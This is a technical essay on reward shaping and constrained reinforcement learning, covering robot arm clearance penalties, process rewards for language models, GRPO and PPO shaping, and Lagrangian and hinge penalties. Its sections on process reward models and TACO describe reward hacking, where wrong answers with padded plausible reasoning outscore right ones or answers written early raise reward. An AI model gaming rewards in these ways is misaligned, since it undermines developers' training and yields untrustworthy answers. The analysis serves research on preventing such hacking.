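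Under that reward, a path one millimetre from a pillar is as good as a path five centimetres away, and usually shorter. Hao added a penalty that starts 80 millimetres from the pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer. Roboticists call such a function an "artificial potential field", but it isn't potential-based shaping, because the penalty depends on the arm's current position and isn't reversed when the arm moves away. A potential-based term would subtract reward as the arm approached a pillar and add nearly all of it back as the arm moved away, so skimming past would remain the best path.

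The penalty increased the average minimum clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres. Hao then tested the trained policies on thicker pillars, with 30 runs for each reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without a collision.

| Pillar radius | With the proximity penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| 35 mm | 94.3 | 69.3 |
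| 40 mm | 94.3 | 32.9 |
| 55 mm | 89.4 | 9.5 |

The two rewards are statistically indistinguishable at the training radius, so a developer who tested only at that radius would have had no reason to add the term.

Hao also tried increasing the collision penalty. A factor of 25 left the clearance at 9.9 millimetres, and a factor of 50 raised it to 17.3, with only two of ten runs staying above 50 percent on the thickest pillars. However large the penalty is, it is constant everywhere outside the pillar, so it does not reward the arm for keeping a distance once it has stopped colliding.

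The wider margin made paths about 19 percent longer, and the arm missed more goals at the far edge of its range. The margin is a fixed distance learned at one pillar radius, so a thick enough pillar would exceed it. Hao did not compare the penalty with methods that impose an explicit safety limit. The simulated arm could pass through pillars, so collisions had milder consequences than they would in a real workshop.

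### Process rewards for language models

A language model that works through a maths problem usually gets a single reward at the end, based on whether its answer is right. Developers often add process rewards to give it more to learn from, typically by having a second model score each line of the reasoning. These scores can outweigh the reward for the answer. If each plausible line is worth one point and a right answer is also worth one, a solution with ten plausible lines and a wrong answer scores 10, while one with four plausible lines and a right answer scores 5.

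In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 model responses to 5,750 prompts. Each line of reasoning has a label of 1 or −1, and each response is marked right or wrong. They added up each response's process and outcome rewards, then checked which responses to each prompt had the highest total. They repeated this with three corrected versions of the process reward. The table gives percentages of all responses.

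| Process reward | Right and highest | Right but not highest | Wrong but highest | Wrong and not highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| DELTA, an earlier correction | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Average subtracted from each line | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Action-dependent correction | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

The 44.8 percent is less alarming than it looks, because with about 15 responses per prompt and no ties, most right responses would fail to have the highest total even if another right response always did. The optimal set has still changed, since right answers that used to tie no longer do. The 3.2 percent is more worrying, because those wrong responses make up 30 percent of all the responses with the highest total. For a sizeable share of prompts, then, the reward is higher for a wrong answer than for any right one in the dataset.

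This exercise re-scores an existing dataset, and Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on any of these rewards. The zeros in the last two rows follow from the algebra of the corrections and would appear in any dataset. The 3.2 percent could be higher in training, because optimisation would favour long, plausible padding that may be rare in the dataset. It could also be lower, because a developer would probably give the process reward a smaller weight. For responses of at most ten lines, a weight below 0.05 per line would stop a wrong answer from beating a right one, because the process totals would then differ by less than 1.

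### Corrections that cancel over a whole response

Subtracting the average from each line's score makes the scores for a response add up to zero. The total reward then equals the outcome reward, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. But GRPO, the group-based method that Dong and colleagues used, normally gives each response a single score and applies it to every token. If the corrected process reward adds zero to that score, it has no effect on training.

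An exact potential-based term has the same problem. Without discounting, which is usual for language models, it adds −Φ(prompt) to the total reward of every response to a prompt, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average. The term can help only if the training method assigns different credit to different steps. The action-dependent correction is a partial exception, because it raises all correct responses to the same total but can leave wrong responses with different totals, and GRPO can learn from those differences.

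Subtracting the average causes a new problem when credit is assigned step by step. Suppose a response has three lines and the first two are each labelled 1. The model can finish with a right answer whose last line is wrongly labelled −1, or with a wrong answer whose last line is labelled 1. In the first case the average is 1/3, so the last line's corrected score is −4/3, and adding the outcome reward of 1 gives −1/3. In the second case the average is 1 and the last line gets 0. The right answer still has the higher total across all three lines, 1 against 0. But many step-level methods credit a step only with the rewards from that step onwards, and would therefore push the model towards the wrong answer.

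Potential-based shaping avoids this because its rewards from any step onwards add up to minus the potential of the state at that step, whatever the model does next. Subtracting the average doesn't have this property. A weak last line lowers the average, which raises the scores of the earlier lines, but this kind of learner no longer counts those scores by the time it writes the last line.

Developers can also add step-level credit to GRPO directly. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a model that searches for information before answering. Training gives the words of each search query extra credit based on how informative the query was. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, this method averaged 43.0 percent exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, 1.6 points above the strongest method that scored only whole responses. The model also continues to learn when every response in a group is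 wrong, because the outcome reward then favours no response over any other and the update follows the added signal alone. This helps if informative queries lead to right answers, but if they don't, the outcome reward cannot correct the added signal in those groups.

### What group normalisation does to the guarantee

After subtracting the average, GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, which weakened the penalties in Dong and colleagues' runs. The division is harmless when an exact potential-based term is included in each response's total score, because the term adds the same number to every total and so changes neither the differences nor the spread. Normalising the shaping rewards separately can stop them cancelling. For example, a gain of 0.3 in one turn and a loss of 0.3 in the next add up to zero. If the spread across the group is 0.1 in the first turn and 0.3 in the second,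 division turns them into 3 and −1, leaving a net gain of 2.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, encountered this with a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. They ask the model for an answer just before it uses the tool and again afterwards, and score each answer 1 if right and −1 if wrong. They take the difference between the two scores as the value of using the tool, and normalise these differences within a group, separately from the outcome reward.

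Suppose the tool corrects a wrong answer in one response out of eight and changes nothing in the other seven. Normalisation turns the difference of 2 into about 2.6. If the tool corrects four of the eight responses instead, each difference of 2 becomes 1. The reward for an identical improvement depends on the rest of the group, so no fixed potential can produce it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the link to potential-based shaping "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

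The method also has a gap that normalisation did not cause. A full potential-based term would subtract the potential when the response ends, but the method's term does not. A response that was right before and after using the tool therefore gets 0, while one that was wrong before and right afterwards gets 2, although both end with the right answer. In principle, this rewards a model for leaving the question unsolved until it has used the tool. The method limits the risk by weighting this signal at 0.15, compared with 1 for the outcome.

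Even without the guarantee, rewarding the difference between the two scores protected against a simpler exploit. Feng and colleagues also trained a version that rewarded their sum, so the model could increase its reward by writing down its answer early, where both scores would count it. This gains nothing when the reward is the difference, because it raises both scores equally. Accuracy with the sum rose fastest at first, but then stalled and ended below ordinary GRPO. It averaged 67.5 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0 percent with the difference.

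### Potential-based shaping in a search agent

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) match the theorem more closely in *TIPS*. They trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. Their potential is the logarithm of the probability that a "teacher" model gives to the correct answer, based on everything found so far. A search that raises this probability earns a positive reward, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training, and they usually replaced it with a newer copy every 200 steps. They set the final potential to zero and did not discount, so the terms cancel as the theorem requires.

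They used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. PPO reinforces a token when the reward that follows exceeds the critic's prediction. In their setup, the shaping rewards from any token onwards sum to the negative of the scaled potential at the start of that turn, which the model can no longer influence. A perfect critic would predict this sum, PPO would subtract it, and training would proceed as if there were no shaping. The benefit must therefore come from the critic being imperfect. As in Wiewiora's tables, the potential supplies a first guess at how promising each situation is, which helps the critic while it is still learning.

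With Qwen2.5-7B, shaping raised the average exact-match score over seven benchmarks from 37.3 percent, for PPO with only an outcome reward, to 41.7 percent. The headline improvement of 11.8 percent in *TIPS* is this 4.4-point gain divided by the PPO score. Most of the gain came from questions that require several facts. The score rose from 8.9 to 17.1 percent on MuSiQue, which consists of such questions, but only from 42.0 to 43.4 percent on Natural Questions, which are mostly simpler. Shaping also beat plain PPO on all four other models tested, by between 7 and 34 percent in relative terms.

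Part of the gap reflects problems in training the baselines. Plain PPO got worse during training on the harder questions and only partly recovered, and GRPO collapsed after about 320 steps. The results are good evidence that shaping made training more stable, but they cannot confirm that the optimal policy stayed the same. None of these models came close to an optimum, and a shaping term that moved the optimum slightly could have produced the same scores.

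Comparisons with other step-level rewards are more informative about the form of the term. This table shows average exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

| Reward for each turn | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.3 |
| A fixed bonus for a working search | 29.5 |
| Rises above the highest potential so far, with losses discarded | 35.2 |
| Change in potential, gains and losses | 40.9 |

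The model did worse with either of the two rewards that do not cancel than with no shaping. The fixed bonus resembles the plain bonus for entering the check in the loop example, since it rewards searching whether or not the search helps. Rewarding only new highs breaks the cancellation less obviously, because it never penalizes the model for a decline after a good search. Xie and colleagues suspect instead that the discarded declines contained useful information, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

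The size of the potential also made a large difference, although multiplying a potential by a constant never changes the optimal policy. The best results came when the average shaping reward per turn was between 0.05 and 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. With smaller shaping rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing and its training crashed. With shaping rewards between 0.3 and 1, its relative gain fell from 11.9 to 3.1 percent, and Qwen3-4B ended 3.4 percent below plain PPO.

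The choice of teacher mattered most. Any fixed teacher defines a valid potential, so the theorem holds whether the teacher is a frozen copy of the model or a different model. When Xie and colleagues used Llama3.1-8B as the teacher for the 7-billion-parameter model, its score dropped to 29.0 percent, more than eight points below training without shaping. The score was 30.0 percent when the teacher was a version of Qwen3-4B that they had already trained with their method, even though this teacher answered questions better than the model it was teaching. They conclude that the teacher has to resemble the model in training, because evidence that makes the right answer more likely for one model may help another very little.

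## Constraints, multipliers and why a fixed weight can miss the solution

Potential-based shaping cannot make a safe policy optimal when the base reward favours an unsafe one. A developer who wants to move the optimum has to decide where it should go, and one way to do that is to set a limit on harm. The developer measures harm as a separate number, the cost, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward R(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) is at most d:

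maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Researchers call a reinforcement learning problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. Its solution is the constrained optimum.

In the three-response example, suppose the limit on average harm is 0.05. The careful answer has a harm of 0.1, so the model can't always give it. The best policy gives it half the time and refuses the other half, for an average helpfulness of 0.4. If the model mixed refusals with full answers instead, it could give a full answer only 1 time in 16 under the same limit, and its average helpfulness would be about 0.16.

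### Four conditions for a constrained optimum

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit in one formula:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of harm. Under mild assumptions, the constrained optimum satisfies the four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for some value λ*.

A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit, C(π) ≤ d. An even mix of careful answers and refusals has an average harm of exactly 0.05.

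The multiplier must also be zero or positive, because a negative price would pay the model for causing harm.

Complementary slackness means that λ*(C(π) − d) = 0, so either the harm C(π) equals the limit d or the multiplier λ* is zero. If the limit were 0.9, the model could always give the full answer, which has a harm of 0.8. Raising the limit further would not improve the objective, so λ* would be zero.

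Stationarity means that ∇R = λ*∇C, where ∇ is the gradient. Any small change to the policy then changes the reward by λ* times as much as it changes the cost. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from refusal to the careful answer adds 0.006 to helpfulness and 0.001 to harm, so λ* is 6.

The multiplier also measures how fast the reward rises as the limit increases. If the developer raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the model can give the careful answer 60 percent of the time, and helpfulness rises by 0.06, six times the increase in the limit.

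### When a penalty preserves the constrained optimum

Suppose a developer drops the limit and trains on R(π) − P(C(π)) instead, where the penalty P depends only on the average harm C(π). At a constrained optimum with harm d, ∇R = λ*∇C, so the gradient of the new objective, ∇R − P′(d)∇C, equals (λ* − P′(d))∇C. Unless ∇C is zero, the constrained optimum is a stationary point of the new objective only if the slope of the penalty at the limit, P′(d), equals the multiplier λ*.

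The slope of a fixed weighted penalty is its weight w everywhere, so w has to equal λ*. In the example, with w = 5, moving a percentage point from refusal to the careful answer gains 0.006 − 0.005 = 0.001, so training drifts towards always giving the careful answer. With w = 7, the same move loses 0.001, so training drifts towards refusal.

Matching the slope is necessary but not sufficient, because a stationary point can also be the worst point of an objective or lie on a flat stretch.

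An extra penalty can leave the solution unchanged if the developer also keeps the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a term proportional to the square of the excess cost in *CSPO*. At or below the limit, both the term and its slope are zero, and they prove that the constrained problem has the same KKT solutions with or without it. The multiplier attached to the limit still supplies the necessary slope. The squared term could not do this alone, because its slope at the limit is 0 and the three-response example needs 6.

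### What each weight selects

With a fixed weight on harm, the three-response example has these optimal policies:

| Weight on harm | Optimal policy | Average helpfulness | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Always the full answer | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Between 0.43 and 6 | Always the careful answer | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 6 | Any mixture of careful answers and refusals | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.1 |
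| Above 6 | Always refuse | 0.1 | 0 |

A developer who raised the weight gradually would see harm fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and then to 0, without settling at 0.05. The only weights that reliably keep harm within the limit lead to constant refusal, which gives up three quarters of the helpfulness achievable within that limit. At a weight of exactly 6, the correct multiplier, every mixture scores 0.1, so the objective does not favor the even mix.

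With a harm limit of 0.1, any weight between 0.43 and 6 gives the constrained optimum, but only because the careful answer's harm happens to equal the limit.

The problem is usually milder with many prompts. Suppose the limit applies to the average harm over a thousand prompts, each with its own trade-off between help and harm. As the weight rises, the model switches to safer responses on one prompt at a time, so the average harm falls in small steps and some weight brings it close to almost any limit. If many prompts have nearly the same trade-off, the model switches on all of them at nearly the same weight, and the average harm again falls in a large jump.

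### A solution that the correct weight turns into the worst point

In the three-response example, the correct weight at least leaves the solution tied for best. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where it doesn't, adapted from work by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x increases over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows. If ε is 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52, with a loss of 0.87. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), which is about 0.58 for this ε.

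With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c, this function curves downwards throughout the range, so its minimum is at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the loss is 1, the highest possible. If c is exactly 1, both ends are minima.

The correct multiplier makes the solution stationary, as the slope condition requires, but the solution is now the maximum of the penalised loss. With c = 0.58, the penalised loss is 1.15 at the solution, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2. Gradient descent moves to 0 if it starts slightly below the solution and to π/2 if it starts slightly above.

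Either run would look like ordinary convergence. Weighted sums of losses are common in machine learning, and Korshunova argues in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* that it is almost impossible to detect when they cause problems.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems, where the loss and the cost both curve upwards, the constrained solution minimises the weighted sum if the fixed weight equals the multiplier. This justifies using a fixed weight in those problems, but training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

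### Searching for the right weight

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while requiring that no more than half of its connections remain active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5 percent active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 percent. They then repeatedly split the interval between those two weights, and after five more training runs they reached 50.5 percent with a weight of 0.221. A method that adjusts the weight during training can do this in one run, and in a separate timing test it took 1.6 percent longer per run.

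This experiment is evidence about how much work tuning takes, not about whether a fixed weight can miss solutions, because the number of active connections changed gradually with the weight. Ramirez and colleagues also say that too large a weight hurts performance by removing too many connections, but their results don't show this. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 percent in every run and 99.97 percent in the sparsest.

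In their other experiment, a linear classifier had to put at least 70 percent of 200 points into class 0, although only half belonged there. That forces at least 40 mistakes, so the best possible accuracy within the limit is 80 percent. They compared fixed weights with an adaptive multiplier, using the same range of values for the weights and the multiplier's step sizes. The table shows the percentage of points put into class 0, then the accuracy.

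| Weight or step size | Fixed weight | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.75 / 99.75 | 60 / 90 |
| 0.1 | 49.75 / 99.75 | 70 / 80 |
| 1 | 50.5 / 99.5 | 70 / 80 |
| 2.15 | 76 / 74 | 69.75 / 80.25 |
| 4.6 | 99.75 / 50.25 | 70 / 80 |
| 100 | 100 / 50 | 69.75 / 80.25 |

Most fixed weights either had no effect or pushed nearly every point into class 0, whereas the multiplier came within a quarter of a percentage point of the target at every step size from 0.00215 to 100. The comparison somewhat favours the multiplier, because it used the actual count of points in class 0. The fixed penalty had to use a smooth approximation, since a count has no useful gradient. A finer search between 1 and 2.15 might also have found a fixed weight that put about 70 percent of points in class 0.

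Ramirez and colleagues concede that fixed penalties fit standard training code and are often adequate after moderate tuning. They also consider penalties more natural when a measured quantity is only a proxy and has no meaningful threshold. Their objection doesn't apply to hinge penalties and other penalties that act only on the excess over a limit. Constrained training can also fail, because a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

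### Why the duality gap is zero

Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so multipliers might be unreliable in reinforcement learning, as they are in the cosine example. To check, we can compare the reward of the constrained optimum with the bounds that multipliers give. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least that reward. The lowest of these values over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore the tightest upper bound that multipliers can give, and the duality gap is the difference between this bound and the reward of the constrained optimum.

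In the three-response example with a limit of 0.05, the highest value is 0.45 with a multiplier of 5, 0.4 with 6 and 0.45 with 7. The lowest of these, 0.4, equals the reward of the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the best multiplier gives an estimate of 0.5, but the solution's loss is 0.87, so the gap is 0.37.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero in constrained decision processes with bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The proof describes a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is each combination's frequency times its reward, summed over all combinations. The expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in the frequencies.

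Averaging the frequencies of two policies also gives frequencies that some policy can produce. For example, averaging those of the best policies for limits of 0.02 and 0.08 gives a policy whose cost is at most 0.05 and whose reward is halfway between theirs. The best reward for a limit of 0.05 is therefore at least that high. So a graph of the best reward against the limit never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which rules out a gap.

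The cosine problem lacks this property because it allows only a single value of x. Choosing between 0 and π/2 at random with equal probability would give an average cosine of 0.5 and an average sine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87 and equals the multiplier's estimate.

The result is approximate for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within a small error, the error in the frequencies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that error, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. The result can also fail when the developer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves and wants a policy that does well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive with this uncertainty and zero without it.

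### The right value but the wrong policy

When the gap is zero, the correct multiplier gives the correct reward, but training with it doesn't necessarily give the correct policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that has to monitor two regions. From a base, the agent can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

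Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ per step in one region and λ₂ per step in the other. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, including the correct one. The correct multipliers are therefore both 1, but they don't determine which policy the agent should follow.

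This example reflects a general problem. An ordinary decision process, including one whose reward is a weighted sum, always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If every solution to the constrained problem has to randomise, then at the correct multiplier at least one non-random policy scores as well as those solutions without solving the problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about a broader class of goals that includes constrained decision processes, and shows that no fixed reward for states and actions can express such goals in general.

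*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares optimizing a policy against a fixed multiplier to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move at random a third of the time. Every strategy breaks even against that opponent, but only playing the same way is safe, because the opponent could change strategy to exploit any other. Likewise, the correct policy is the one that would remain best if the multiplier could respond to it.

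The post also shows that the best behaviour in a state can depend on how often the agent starts there. In one example, an agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but uses up 1 unit of a safety allowance. Each start on the right adds 1 unit to the allowance. If 60 percent of starts are on the left, the agent should stay there in a third of those starts. If 80 percent are on the left, it should stay in three quarters of them, and a policy trained for the first mix would exceed the allowance. Similarly, a model that meets a harm limit averaged over its training prompts can exceed that limit when users send riskier ones.

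Randomising also has drawbacks that the reward doesn't measure. According to the post, a company may find it hard to explain or reproduce a decision that depended on chance. But forbidding randomisation can reduce the reward considerably, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits can be computationally intractable.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Instead of choosing a weight in advance, a developer can let training adjust it. After each update to the policy, the algorithm changes the multiplier by

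λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". The developer still has to choose η, but a poor choice mainly affects how training reaches the limit, whereas a poor fixed weight changes the problem.

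*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared the two approaches on six simulated robots. The robots earned reward for moving but had to keep their average motor torque below 25 percent. The table compares one of the fixed weights with the adaptive multiplier.

| Robot | Torque, weight 0.1 (%) | Reward, weight 0.1 | Torque, adaptive (%) | Reward, adaptive |
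|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8 | 16.5 | 24.0 | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6 | 823.5 | 25.2 | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7 | 865.9 | 26.0 | 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5 | 1151.8 | 24.3 | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9 | −0.4 | 26.7 | 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6 | 1012.2 | 15.2 | 1031.5 |

The same weight was too small for two of the robots and pushed the other four far below the limit, leaving one with no reward. None of the fixed weights kept the humanoid within its limit. The adaptive multiplier brought five robots close to 25 percent, but three of them finished slightly above that, and the multiplier did worse than the fixed weight on the walker. Tessler and colleagues tried only three non-zero weights, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, so a careful search might have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

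### Policies that are correct only on average

An adaptive multiplier doesn't remove the tie at the correct value. Suppose that in the three-response example the multiplier starts at 5.9, η is 4, and the model fully adapts to each new multiplier. At 5.9 the model always gives the careful answer, which puts harm 0.05 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 6.1. The model then always refuses, which puts harm 0.05 under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 5.9 and the cycle repeats forever. Averaged over the rounds, the model gives the careful answer half the time and refuses half the time, which is the correct mix. But a developer who stops training gets a model with either twice the permitted harm or one that refuses everything.

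In their 2019 paper, Paternain and colleagues concluded that methods of this kind converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, in the paper with the monitoring example, the same four authors showed that the policies need not converge. They could still guarantee that an agent will meet its requirements in the long run, with nearly the best possible reward, if it keeps updating its multipliers while it operates.

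They therefore trained a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and they kept updating the multipliers after training. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind in one region. A language model built this way would keep a running total of the harm it had caused, so its answers to earlier users could affect whether it refused a later one.

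Another option is to save every policy from training and pick one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees cover only this mixture. Storing so many models is impractical, and any one of them may break the limit badly. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't help, because that generally doesn't average their policies. In practice developers deploy the final policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

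### Reducing the oscillation

The swings are larger when the policy responds late to the multiplier. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulation of the usual method, which updates the policy gradually, the multiplier for one region passed 1 about 8,000 rounds before the policy switched. The multiplier kept growing during that delay, so the agent strayed further from its requirements than it would have if the policy had switched immediately.

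The relative speed of the two updates also matters. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* tests this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy chooses each action half the time. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the policy slowly settled at one half. When the multiplier changed more slowly, the standard arrangement, which Tessler and colleagues used, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes.

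Engineers have long dealt with similar swings in thermostats and other controllers. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the standard update responds only to the accumulated excess. They add terms for the current excess and its rate of change, so the multiplier can react before a large excess builds up. This reduced violations during training and set a new best result on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation than both earlier methods.

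The augmented Lagrangian breaks the tie by adding a squared penalty for missing the limit. In the three-response example with λ = 6, all mixtures of careful answers and refusals have a Lagrangian value of 0.4. Subtracting 50 times the squared distance from the limit leaves the even mix at 0.4 but lowers both extremes to 0.275, so the even mix, which is the correct policy, becomes the only best one. The squared term can also turn the peak in the cosine example into a valley. Using an equivalent method, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

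Lu and colleagues prove that an augmented Lagrangian method brings the final policy, rather than an average, as close as desired to the constrained optimum. The proof covers policies stored as tables and a simple parametric family. Under their bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of gradient evaluations by up to 64. With neural networks on simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as established methods. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) seeks similar guarantees for agents that have to explore and learn from their own experience.

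For neural networks, the guarantees are usually weaker. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, prove that their method approaches a point where the four KKT conditions approximately hold. But those conditions can also hold at poor solutions. In the cosine example, x = 0 satisfies all four with a multiplier of zero, although it has the highest loss of any permitted choice. In the three-response example, a softmax model that always refuses also satisfies all four.

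## Penalties that recover the constrained solution at a finite weight

An adaptive multiplier has to find the right weight, and at that weight many policies may tie. A developer can often avoid both problems by changing the shape of the penalty. A fixed weighted penalty charges for all harm, including harm that the limit permits. A hinge penalty charges only for the excess, so the objective becomes

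R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d),

where κ is the weight. A policy within the limit keeps its whole reward.

In the three-response example with a harm limit of 0.05, the best permitted policy gives the careful answer half the time and refuses otherwise. Four policies score as follows with a hinge penalty:

| Weight κ | Always refuse | Half careful, half refuse | Always careful | Always the full answer |
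|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −2.75 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −3.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −4.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −4.3 | −74 |

With the hinge penalty, the even mix is the only optimal policy at every weight above 6, the value of the multiplier. A fixed weighted penalty of 7 led to constant refusal because it penalized even permitted harm, and refusing avoided that penalty. The hinge penalizes only harm above the permitted level, so it removes that incentive to refuse.

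### Why any weight above the multiplier works

Let π* be the constrained optimum and λ* its multiplier. Suppose that π* also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, as it does when the duality gap is zero. Now take any policy π whose harm exceeds the limit by some amount e. If κ is greater than λ*, then

R(π) − κe < R(π) − λ*e ≤ R(π*).

The first inequality holds because κ is greater than λ*. The second holds because R(π) − λ*e is the Lagrangian value of π, which cannot be higher than that of π*. Any policy that exceeds the limit therefore has a lower penalised objective than π*. Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so the penalised problem has exactly the same optimal set as the constrained one. A penalty with this property at a finite weight is called exact.

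*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives this proof for a concave reward and a convex cost. Expected reward and cost are linear in the visit frequencies, so the result also covers constrained decision processes, as long as the developer can choose among all policies. If several limits share one weight κ, it must exceed the largest of their multipliers.

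The idea is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Willard Zangwill showed in 1967 that a finite weight can be enough to recover the constrained solution in convex problems, and Tomasz Pietrzykowski extended the idea to local optima of nonconvex problems in 1969. Shih-Ping Han and Olvi Mangasarian published a systematic account in 1979.

### How much weight is enough

The threshold depends on a multiplier that the developer usually doesn't know. The proof also assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the limit with a margin. This condition helps when the multiplier is unknown.

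Suppose a policy π₀ stays below the limit by a margin ξ. At the multiplier λ*, its Lagrangian value is at least R(π₀) + λ*ξ, and this cannot exceed R(π*). Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π₀)) / ξ.

In the example, constant refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and stays 0.05 below the limit. The best permitted policy has a helpfulness of 0.4, so the bound is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.05 = 6, which happens to be the exact multiplier. A developer who doesn't know the best permitted policy's helpfulness can use 1 instead, the highest helpfulness of any response. The bound is then 18, and any weight above 18 is certain to work.

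A narrow margin makes the bound less useful. If the limit were 0.01, the bound would be 90, although the multiplier would still be 6.

If no point satisfies the constraint with room to spare, there may be no finite weight that recovers the constrained solution. Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, which permits only x = 0. With penalty weight κ, the penalised objective x − κx² peaks at x = 1/(2κ). A weight of 100 gives 0.005 and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.0005, but no finite weight gives zero.

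### The boundary case

At a weight of exactly 6, the even mix and constant careful answers tie in the table at 0.4, and every mixture between them gets the same score. The constrained optimum is still one of the best policies but not the only one, so training could stop at a policy with twice the permitted harm.

Several papers state the condition too loosely. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) brought exact penalties to constrained policy training with a method called P3O. According to its theorem, the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal set if the weight is at least the largest multiplier. The proof rules out policies over the limit by contradiction, using a chain of "less than or equal to" steps. But at a weight of 6, every step is an equality for the policy that always gives the careful answer,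 so there is no contradiction. The other half of the theorem, that the constrained optimum is among the best policies, still holds when the weight equals the largest multiplier.

Milosevic and colleagues also write "at least" in their main-text theorem, but that theorem relies on a general result in their appendix, which correctly requires a weight strictly above the multiplier. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) state the strict condition in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*.

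The error is easy to fix, and hardly anyone will choose a weight exactly equal to the multiplier, but weights near the boundary are still a poor choice. At a weight of 6.01, always giving the careful answer scores 0.3995 and the even mix scores 0.4, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide.

### Squared penalties overshoot

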